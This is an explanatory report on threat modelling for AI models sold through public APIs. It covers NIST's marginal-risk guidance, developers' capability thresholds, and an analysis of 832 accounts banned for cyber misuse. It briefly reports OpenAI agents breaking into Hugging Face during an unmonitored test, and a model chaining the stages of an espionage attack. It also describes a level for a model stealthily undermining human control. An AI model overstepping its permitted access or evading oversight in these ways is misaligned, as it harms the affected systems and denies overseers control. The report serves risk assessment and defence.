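# Threat modelling for AI capabilities available through public APIs below developers' critical thresholds

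## What a threat model of public AI access has to estimate

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack happens, where it might come from and what it would do. The resulting threat model is a structured account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do, which steps they need to take and what harm would follow. A hospital's threat model might describe a criminal group that wants a ransom, already holds some stolen passwords, needs to reach the patient records, and would close the operating theatres for a week if it succeeded. Security teams wrote accounts like this long before general-purpose AI models existed, but the criminal group can now rent such a model as a tool.

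It can do so through a public API, which lets any paying customer send requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. A gang might use the same API to impersonate a shop in emails to its customers that the shop uses to answer them. Because the model stays on these servers, the developer can watch how accounts behave and close them. With an open-weight model, the developer has no account to close, because anyone with a good enough computer can download the model's parameters and run it without the developer's controls.

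Developers test their models before release and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's own framework calls for extra safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large AI developers' industry body, gives the example of a system that could provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Each developer words its thresholds differently. A capability is below-threshold if the developer judges that it has not reached the threshold, and developers usually sell models of that kind to the public.

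The hospital's security team knows that attackers can rent a model whose developer calls it safe to release. The team has to decide whether to expect more attacks, better attacks, attackers it hasn't faced before, or no change it would notice. The developer's judgement doesn't settle this, because the developer was answering a narrower question.

### Uplift, marginal risk and the steps of an attack

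Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the tools already available. If a gang gets ten replies per thousand fraudulent messages written by hand, and fifteen per thousand written by a model, the uplift is five replies per thousand. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to society beyond what exists without it. Uplift can be large while marginal risk is small, as when a model triples the output of one three-person gang but adds almost nothing to the risk society faces. A model that makes every fraudster in the world two per cent more productive gives each of them tiny uplift, but may add a good deal of risk overall.

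The value of uplift also depends on which stage of the attack it affects. Security people describe a cyberattack as a kill chain, the sequence of stages from finding a target to causing the harm. A group that extorts hospitals has to choose one, get in, reach the systems that matter, disable them and collect the money. If reaching those systems takes most of the group's time, a model that halves the time spent choosing a target changes very little. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, says that misuse in general usually requires a chain of tasks to cause harm, and that a model helps with only some of them. NIST therefore suggests looking for the bottleneck, the stage that currently holds a given group back.

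A model's capabilities at any stage also depend on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and carry out many steps by itself. With scaffolding, a model that could otherwise only comment on a pasted server log can open the log, search it, read the results and search again. NIST points out that people keep building better scaffolding after a model's release, in far more ways than an evaluator could try in a few weeks, and that nobody yet has a good method for estimating how much this helps. A test score from launch day may therefore understate what attackers can do with the same model a year later.

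### The five quantities

A threat model of public AI access has to estimate who the attackers are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed, how much harm a success does, and how each of these changes with the AI model.

Nobody can list the attackers one by one. NIST recommends grouping them by motive and sophistication, as defenders already do. State-linked groups form one class and financially motivated criminals another, and each class divides into groups that develop their own tools and groups that use what is on the market. Sellers of stolen access, politically motivated hackers and lone individuals need classes too. The grouping matters because the same ability has different consequences depending on who uses it. Automated discovery of software flaws gives a criminal organisation and an intelligence service different opportunities, and NIST treats them as separate threat profiles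 (its term for roughly what a threat model contains).

There are published counts of how often attacks occur, but victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that worked than one that failed. The chance of success depends on the defences and on whether the attacker can try again. A model that gets a task right one time in fifty is still useful if failed attempts have no consequences, but it is nearly useless against a closely watched network, where one mistake may expose the attack. NIST asks evaluators to state which of these situations they have in mind before they decide what score would be worrying.

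Harm per success includes more than the money stolen. NIST counts lost revenue during downtime, lost trust and the cost of defences. Damage to privacy or national security has no market price, so the draft suggests estimating it from what companies and governments already pay to prevent it, or not measuring it in money at all.

The remaining quantity to estimate is the model's effect. NIST names three ways in which a model can increase the volume of successful attacks. Automation lets each attacker make more attempts with the same resources. Attainment raises the share of attempts that succeed. Accessibility brings in people who could not have attempted the attack before. In the draft's example of automation, a model completely takes over a task that accounts for 20% of the time an attack requires. Each attack then takes 80% of the former time, so an attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times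 as many. If the yearly harm was *B* before, it becomes 1.25 × *B*, and the marginal risk of that capability is 0.25 × *B*.

NIST acknowledges that harm is unlikely to rise in exact proportion to the number of attempts. If the extra targets are harder than the ones attackers chose first, 25% more attempts may produce less than 25% more harm. The increase could exceed 25% if cheaper attacks draw in new attackers and make it worthwhile to target victims who were previously too poor. The calculation gives a starting figure, and most of the effort goes into arguing about which way to correct it and by how much.

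The three terms do not cover harm per success. A team has to estimate changes in it separately, because a model that helped thieves recognise the most valuable records in a stolen file would increase the damage without increasing the number of thefts.

### More than the model: who is already close

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares a harmful outcome to a gate whose height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how severe it is. Each actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder. The actor's existing money, expertise, staff, equipment and access are rungs, and a model adds more. A model can explain how uranium enrichment works but cannot supply centrifuges, so a novice with a model remains far below the gate, while a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry may lack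 only rungs that a model can add.

CSIS concludes from this that an evaluation should report six things: the harmful outcome; the actor and what that actor already has; the bottleneck the model eases; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the human and physical obstacles that remain; and whether the same ability also strengthens defence. Test reports can easily omit the last of these. Hospitals can use the same models as their attackers, so a threat model that counts the help to attackers but not to defenders will overestimate the risk.

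The effect of a small increase in capability depends on how many actors are just short of being able to carry out an attack, which can't be estimated by looking at a single actor. If there are five, the increase is a problem for the police, but if there are fifty thousand, it changes what every hospital has to spend on security.

### Choosing the baseline

Uplift is always measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. In an invented example, a team gives three groups of 100 volunteers each the same harmless exercise of finding a planted flaw in a practice program within a day. Twenty volunteers succeed with a search engine, 54 with a free open-weight model, and 60 with the newly released model, which they reach through its public API. The new model's uplift is 40 percentage points over the search engine and 6 over the free model.

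Both figures are correct. The 6 points are roughly what would change if the developer withdrew its model and everyone switched to the free one. The 40 points are closer to what the hospital needs to know if it designed its defences when attackers had search engines. Using the developer's figure to answer the hospital's question would be misleading.

NIST tells developers to account for the tools already available to attackers, including existing models. However, a free model that requires costly hardware and a patient engineer is available to some criminals but not, in practice, to others. If most of a group would never get the model running, the baseline for that group is closer to what they could do with a search engine, and an easy-to-use rented service gives them more uplift than it would if they could already run the free model.

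Baselines also change over time. Suppose, in another invented example, that a new model appears every few months and each lets 6 more volunteers in 100 succeed than the model before it. Every developer can truthfully report that its release added little, but after six releases the success rate has risen by 36 percentage points. Comparing each model only with its latest rival can never reveal this total, since each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The easy remedy is to report uplift against current alternatives, for decisions about a single release, and also against a fixed point in the past, for decisions about defence.

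### Why "below threshold" does not mean "harmless"

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically design their safety frameworks for severe risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from advanced cyberattacks. These events are rare but have very large consequences. Most computer crime consists of frequent, small incidents, and a model can make many of them easier to carry out without coming near a critical threshold.

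A calculation with invented figures shows how this adds up. The figures describe crews that defraud small businesses over one year, with and without access to a public model.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Attempts per crew | 40 | 50 |
| Attempts that succeed | 2.5% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total loss | $20 million | $36 million |

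No row above the total rises by more than a quarter, and an evaluator who saw only one of these changes would probably call it modest. Multiplied together, they raise the total by 80%, or $16 million a year. If the same model also raises the yearly probability of a rare $10 billion attack from 0.2% to 0.3%, the expected yearly loss from that attack rises by 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million. In this hypothetical example, everyday fraud, which the capability threshold doesn't cover, accounts for more of the model's marginal risk than the rare attack does.

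There are good objections to this argument, but none of them justifies inferring "no effect" from "below threshold". Few people would regard a steady $16 million of scattered losses as worse than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion catastrophe, even though the average loss is higher, because society can absorb scattered losses and may not recover from a catastrophe. That is a sound reason for developers to aim their strongest safeguards at catastrophes. The increase in the probability of catastrophe is also a guess, and if it were really 1 percentage point, the comparison would reverse. Finally, the 400 new crews in the table are probably less skilled than the old ones, so adding them should lower the success rate. A security team that wants the figures in the right-hand column has to estimate them itself.

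### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The calculation was about risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, whereas a capability threshold is about what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out this distinction, and the Frontier Model Forum cited it when defining the terms for the industry. A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketch a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause some stated amount of damage must not rise by more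 than some stated number of percentage points.

Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds. Fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that whatever level it has reached is fine. But a risk threshold is only as good as the risk estimate compared with it, and estimates for AI are still very unreliable. A company under pressure to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Capability tests are easier to run and check. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable, modelling how capabilities could lead to harm, and setting the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions then rely mainly on the capability threshold.

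Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a response to the first draft of the NIST guidance of the same name, pressed a similar view. They argued that a comparison of risk estimates with risk thresholds should not determine whether a developer releases a model. (Schuett and Anderljung worked on both papers, so this is not independent support.)

The indirect route works only if someone models how capability translates into risk. If a developer picks a capability threshold by intuition, we can't infer anything about the level of risk from the fact that a model falls below it. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought it was unclear whether the thresholds companies had adopted kept risk acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum favours capability thresholds as a workable compromise, but concedes that they can miss how people use a system after release.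 That is a large omission for public APIs, where the threat model is entirely about use after release.

### What NIST asks about marginal risk

The NIST guidance is voluntary and still in its second draft, published in January 2025. The accompanying announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes, along with new appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. The practices NIST published in October 2026 concern AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The misuse draft covers criminals who rent a model and tell it what to do.

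In its draft, NIST asks developers to write threat profiles before training and, for each one, to estimate the likelihood and impact of harm relative to the tools attackers already have. Developers should consider how many attackers there are, how willing and able they are to act, what physical or social barriers they face, and how prepared potential victims are. For frequent crimes, NIST suggests starting from the harm that already occurs each year and scaling it, as in the 25% example. For rare catastrophes, it suggests multiplying the impact by how much the model raises the likelihood, using numbers from independent experts or past cases.

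NIST lets each organisation decide how much marginal risk is too much, and it acknowledges that no consensus exists on the best way to model cyber misuse. It asks developers to keep their earlier predictions and, where they can get the data, compare them with what similar models did once people were using them. These comparisons would help to build a consensus.

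## How developers classify capabilities below their critical levels

The large developers have mostly answered NIST's question about acceptable marginal risk by setting their own capability thresholds, and few of them name any level below the one that marks a possible catastrophe. The hospital's security team can therefore learn different things from "below threshold" depending on which developer made the model and which kind of attack the team is considering.

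### Google DeepMind's tracked levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the clearest attempt to name a lower level. The company built the framework around critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities the model would need. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe, though there are only two.

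| Domain | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | Uplift to the same actors, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | None | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
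| Harmful manipulation | None | Power to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Substantial acceleration of AI progress, or full automation of any Google team that works on AI capabilities |

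The two weapons levels differ mainly in the size of the harm, which Google DeepMind does not quantify for either level. In the last row, the tracked and critical levels describe different abilities, so a model could reach one without being close to the other.

When a model reaches the weapons TCL, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards for that ability, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and closing accounts. The company tests the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. It releases the model to outside users only after an internal body has found that risk acceptable. For the stealth level, the company repeats the assessment periodically and also assesses risky uses of the model by its own staff.

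For a critical level, Google DeepMind also has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. The company recommends a specific standard of protection against theft of the model's parameters, sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, and aims to inform governments if a model at the critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. None of these measures applies to a tracked level, where the company only has to judge that its protection against theft is adequate.

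The empty cells in the table matter most in the hospital example. Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable to release if it has reached no level, because such a model should be unable to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This reasoning works for weapons, where the framework has levels for both kinds of harm, but not for cyberattacks, where it has no level for significant harm. In principle, a model could therefore help criminals close a hospital for a week without reaching any level.

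Google DeepMind partly addresses this. It may add tracked levels in other domains as its threat modelling develops, and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that the company applies safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development. The cyber domain also has an alert threshold, but reaching it means that severe harm may soon be possible, whereas reaching a tracked level means that a lesser harm already is. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, draws this distinction and praises the tracked levels for making the company act earlier.

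### Levels at other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that currently stop attackers from operating on a larger scale, such as by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

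Both of OpenAI's levels, High and Critical, concern severe harm, so High is not equivalent to a tracked level. A High model makes known routes to severe harm significantly easier, while a Critical model may open a route with no precedent. OpenAI also had "low" and "medium" levels until 2025, when it dropped them because they had played no practical part in its decisions.

Microsoft kept such levels. Its Medium level covers models that help a low-skilled attacker with basic impersonation or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which lists the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. This is close to what the fraud crews in the earlier example would want from a model.

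In the same list, Anthropic's entry is the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic then rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Without a threshold, a company can still test for cyber abilities and restrict them, but it can't report that a model is below one.

Meta's entry describes outcomes instead of abilities. The three outcomes are an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, the exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. No other company's entry includes the last one. Meta also compares a new model with a reference class of comparable models. If the new model is no more capable than those, Meta has grounds to conclude that releasing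 it adds little risk.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar procedure for the whole industry. A developer would first check how much computation went into training the model, then compare its general ability with a reference model's to see whether there has been a material change. This avoids a great deal of testing but, like any comparison with the latest rival, it can miss small steps that add up.

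Google DeepMind and OpenAI partly avoid this problem by defining levels against a fixed baseline. Google DeepMind measures uplift for its misuse levels against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures its High level in biology against the tools available in 2021. But both companies may still consider competitors' current models when deciding on safeguards. Google DeepMind may count it in a model's favour that other public models are equally capable and less well protected. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must also judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The safeguards for a High model can therefore weaken even if the definition of High stays the same.

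### Three meanings of "below threshold"

A model can be below a developer's top level because it reached only a lower level, because it reached no level, or because the developer has not defined any levels. These situations justify very different assumptions about what an attacker could do with the model.

OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did not reach any level in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in that area in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A threat modeller can infer that OpenAI did not believe o3 could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, but not that o3 was useless to a fraud crew.

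CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High, the level below Critical, and rated its successor Critical. OpenAI offers both models only to vetted customers. Calling GPT-5.6 Cyber "below the critical threshold" would be accurate but very misleading, because OpenAI expects a High model to remove the obstacles to larger-scale attacks.

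OpenAI has had no level for persuasion since 2025, when it removed the category from its framework because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It deals with those risks through usage rules and investigations of misuse. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is classified as Critical in cybersecurity but has no classification for persuasion, although persuasion is probably what a fraudster most wants from a model. Anthropic's Claude models have likewise had no level for cybersecurity since February 2026. The absence of a level does not indicate how capable a model is.

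Astra also shows that attackers can rent models that are above a threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI withholds the model's most advanced cyber abilities from ordinary customers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI relies on monitoring and other layers of protection for requests that Astra doesn't refuse. For a model like this, the hospital can't rely on the capability level alone and has to estimate how much ability attackers can still use despite the safeguards.

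### How a developer decides

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest the model may have reached the High or Critical level. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, using the strongest settings and best scaffolding available. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. If the model scores below the preset score on every test, the group may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend nothing further. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous abilities out of the model, or for studies by outsiders. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

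None of the available tests is very close to a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes the main kinds and their faults:

- In capture-the-flag exercises, a model solves set security puzzles in an isolated environment. It knows exactly what it is looking for, which a real attacker often doesn't, and it may have seen published solutions during training.
- Cyber ranges simulate whole networks and so test planning over many steps, but they may have no defenders in them.
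- Question-and-answer benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they stop being informative once models get nearly everything right.
- Controlled trials compare people who have the model with people who have other tools. They are the only kind that measures uplift to humans directly.

Because of these faults, the Forum recommends judging on accumulated evidence from several tests. It admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

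OpenAI's assessment of Astra went through several of these stages. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already been exposed to the material, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke into both, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

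It is harder to show that a model is below a critical level than to show that it has reached one. A model that breaks into a well-protected system has demonstrated that ability, whereas a failed attempt shows only that the testers couldn't get it to succeed with the methods and time they had. OpenAI therefore treats any one-off result as a lower bound on what people may later do with the model. Google DeepMind also warns that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them.

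Developers can allow for this with a safety margin. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that the critical level corresponds to solving 60 out of 100 tasks and that models usually gain 10 tasks between assessments. An alert at 50 is then early enough. But if the gain doubles to 20 tasks, a model could score 49, raise no alert, and reach 69 by the next assessment. The company would have to lower the alert to 40 or test twice as often, and its framework allows either.

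After a model's first release, Google DeepMind checks new versions for material gains in capability and repeats the full assessment only if it finds gains that could undermine its earlier conclusion. A statement that an updated model is below a critical level may therefore be based on a full assessment of an older version and a quick check of the new one.

### Treating a model as High without proof

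In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the High threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for a High model.

This follows fairly directly from treating test results as lower bounds. A score just under the threshold is weak evidence that a model is really below it, because the model's true ability may be higher. The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. Wrongly treating a model as High means some legitimate users meet unnecessary refusals and checks, while wrongly treating it as not High means releasing, without safeguards, a tool that could automate attacks. OpenAI's framework already commits it to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

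OpenAI has done the same in other cases. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it set out how it would strengthen safeguards and expand testing. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical level in cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It confirmed the classification about three weeks later.

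A precautionary label is harder to use as data because "Treated as High" may mean that the model can automate attacks, or that the developer couldn't show that it can't. A threat modeller who counts every High model on the market as a proven attack tool will overestimate what attackers can do. But a developer that waits for proof before applying the label will have models on the market that are more capable than their labels indicate, and underestimating those models is the more dangerous error.

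### Why developers concentrate on severe harm

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. That economic threshold is more than 6,250 times the $16 million of extra fraud in the earlier hypothetical example. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that it can give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address many lesser harms.

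It also tracks an ability only if there is a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the ability. The outcome must be impossible to achieve at the same scale or cost with older tools, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Most fraud fails this last condition because banks can refund victims and the police can arrest some of the people responsible, whereas the harm from an engineered pathogen can't be remedied.

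Strong safeguards also raise computing costs and can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI expects Astra's protections to slow or stop some legitimate work, including by people defending computer systems. A developer that imposed the same checks on every model able to write a convincing email would burden millions of users while inconveniencing a few thousand criminals, many of whom could switch to an open-weight model.

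This is a good argument about where to put safeguards but a weaker one for leaving lesser abilities unmeasured, since a developer could report how much a model helps with fraud without restricting anyone's use of it. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether thresholds should count cumulative uplift, where small gains to many novices could together shift the balance between attackers and defenders. If thresholds should count it, some of what developers now class as lesser harm belongs in the severe category.

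### Vague, hard to compare and self-judged

Critics object that the levels are too vague to check. The GovAI post points out that Google DeepMind doesn't explain what separates significant from severe harm in practice, although that difference is nearly all that distinguishes its two weapons levels. The post also calls the stealth level notably vague, with no indication of which tests would show that a model had reached it. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

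The Frontier Model Forum agrees with much of this, which carries some weight because its members wrote the thresholds. It acknowledges that "significant" uplift is ambiguous, that each developer has to use its own judgement, and that this makes comparison between companies harder. Its reply is that the thresholds are converging on two concerns: substantial help to people with little expertise, and attacks that a model carries out from start to finish by itself. It calls for agreement on what "significant" means and on what counts as a well-protected target. (A 2026 proposal for a harmonised cyber threshold is one attempt at this.)

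Developers' wording has become more similar, but their measurements aren't yet comparable. The Forum gives a partial list of nine public benchmarks that its members cite in their model reports. Seven are listed with only one company, and none with more than three. Two developers can therefore both report that a model is below a cyber threshold even though they ran entirely different tests and worded the threshold differently.

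The most serious of the three complaints is that developers judge their own models. OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The GovAI post similarly criticises Google DeepMind's framework for not specifying who can block a release or when outside experts must be involved. Developers can also misjudge their own models in good faith. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

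OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's release, which is evidence that it does not always judge in its own favour. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This is more outside scrutiny than the 2025 framework required, but under that framework OpenAI's leadership still decides whether a model has reached a level.

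OpenAI also writes the rules it applies. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it gave no date for the new version. Two weeks later it classified Astra as Critical, using almost exactly the 2025 wording. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes it had introduced by November, which were safety cases and a safety review before each move from research to internal use and then to release. A threat modeller comparing labels across these months needs to record which version of the rules each one came from, because a change in the rules can change a model's label even if the model stays the same.

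## What 832 banned accounts show about how attackers use public models

Developers classify a model mainly by tests they run before release. After release, they also have records of what customers, including criminals, ask it to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses such records from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts used generally available models, the kind that the hospital's attackers can rent.

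### How the accounts became data

Anthropic found the accounts through automated detection and investigations by its threat-intelligence team. It banned other accounts during the year, but Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to show what the account holder was doing. They summarised each account's activity, identified the attack methods in the summary, and matched them to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

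The result was 13,873 observed actions, covering all 14 tactics and 482 distinct catalogue entries. Accounts averaged almost 17 actions each, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques per account, so an "action" seems to mean that one account used one technique at least once. If so, an account that asked for help with malware 500 times counts the same as one that asked once.

An entry doesn't show whether an attack took place either. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecommunications company Verizon, used an eleven-month version of the same data covering 793 actors. Verizon says the data group together people who had the model write code for a technique and people who had the model carry it out.

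### What attackers asked for

| Purpose for which the account used a model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Gaining higher privileges or causing the final damage | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement means going from the first computer an attacker controls to others on the same network. In the hospital, a gang might move from a receptionist's computer to the patient records. Only 54 accounts used a model for this, while 574 sought help developing capabilities. Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers use models to prepare and that far fewer use them to make decisions inside a network.

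That is a fair description of the accounts, but models could still be important in the later stages. Many people who write malware never break into a network, so they have no use for a model in lateral movement. If, hypothetically, only 100 of the 832 had broken into a network, more than half of those 100 would have used a model to move through it. A threat modeller would want to know the actual share, but the records don't include it.

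Attackers mostly sought help with familiar techniques. For each technique in the data, Verizon counted the known malicious programs and attack tools that use it. The median was 55, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon infers that organisations don't need to reinvent their defences yet, but they need to keep up with faster attacks.

This is only partly reassuring, because a catalogue of known techniques can show that attackers use rare ones but has no entry for a new one. Guru and colleagues say it also lacks entries for the behaviour that worries them most, a model linking the stages of an attack and deciding what to do next with little human direction. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 worked this way, yet its list of 30 techniques looked much like those of many medium-risk accounts.

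### A score for concern

Counting techniques would have missed that campaign, so Guru and colleagues devised the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which rates each account from 0 to 100. As Guru and colleagues define it, the score is the sum of three components:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clear the actor's intent is, how skilled they appear, what threat intelligence indicates about them, and how they try to avoid detection.
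- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, covers how far the model can enable the requested harm and which interface the actor used. Coding agents and APIs score highest because they can automate actions.
- Impact, worth up to 30, covers the actual or potential consequences of the model's involvement, as judged by investigators and by classifiers, which are automated detectors of misuse.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. The choice between adding and multiplying can reverse a ranking, as three invented cases show.

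| Case | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang builds working malware but has no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| A beginner with no bad intent produces a dangerous tool by accident | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| A fraudster steals a small sum with some help from a model | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 3,375 |

Adding the scores ranks the gang first and the fraudster last, while multiplying them ranks the fraudster first and gives the other two zero, because each has at least one score of zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to know which cases deserve attention, and a developer should notice the gang before it finds a victim.

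Because of this choice, the score doesn't predict success, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The gang has the highest total in the table, but its malware might fail against the first network it attacks. That depends largely on the victim's defences, which ARiES doesn't measure. In ARiES, "vulnerability" refers to the model and its interface, rather than to weaknesses in the target as in the traditional formula. The hospital's team therefore can't read a score of 60 as a 60% chance of a successful attack, or as twice the danger of a score of 30.

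### The rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

Guru and colleagues sort the scores into low, medium, high and critical tiers, which are unrelated to the levels of the same names in OpenAI's framework. The share of accounts scoring medium or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

Almost all of these accounts were rated medium. Verizon reports that in the eleven-month version of the data, less than 1% of the 793 actors, or at most seven, were rated high or critical. The result is therefore about accounts moving from low to medium, and provides very little evidence about the most dangerous attackers.

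Sorting scores into tiers can also make a small change look large. As a hypothetical example, suppose scores in the first half were spread evenly between 30 and 60 and the medium tier began at 50, so that a third of the accounts were medium. If every score then rose by 7 points, 57% would be medium. A rise like the one Anthropic observed could therefore come from a fairly modest change in the underlying scores.

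The cause might be that attackers really did become more dangerous. Guru and colleagues point to changes in what attackers asked for. Account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a network) rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The activities that grew mostly take place after a break-in. The researchers also report that more people with low or middling skill were using models for live operations.

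However, they call this shift subtle. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. The risk labels changed a lot while the requests changed only slightly, which is a little odd and suggests that something besides the mix of techniques was affecting the scores.

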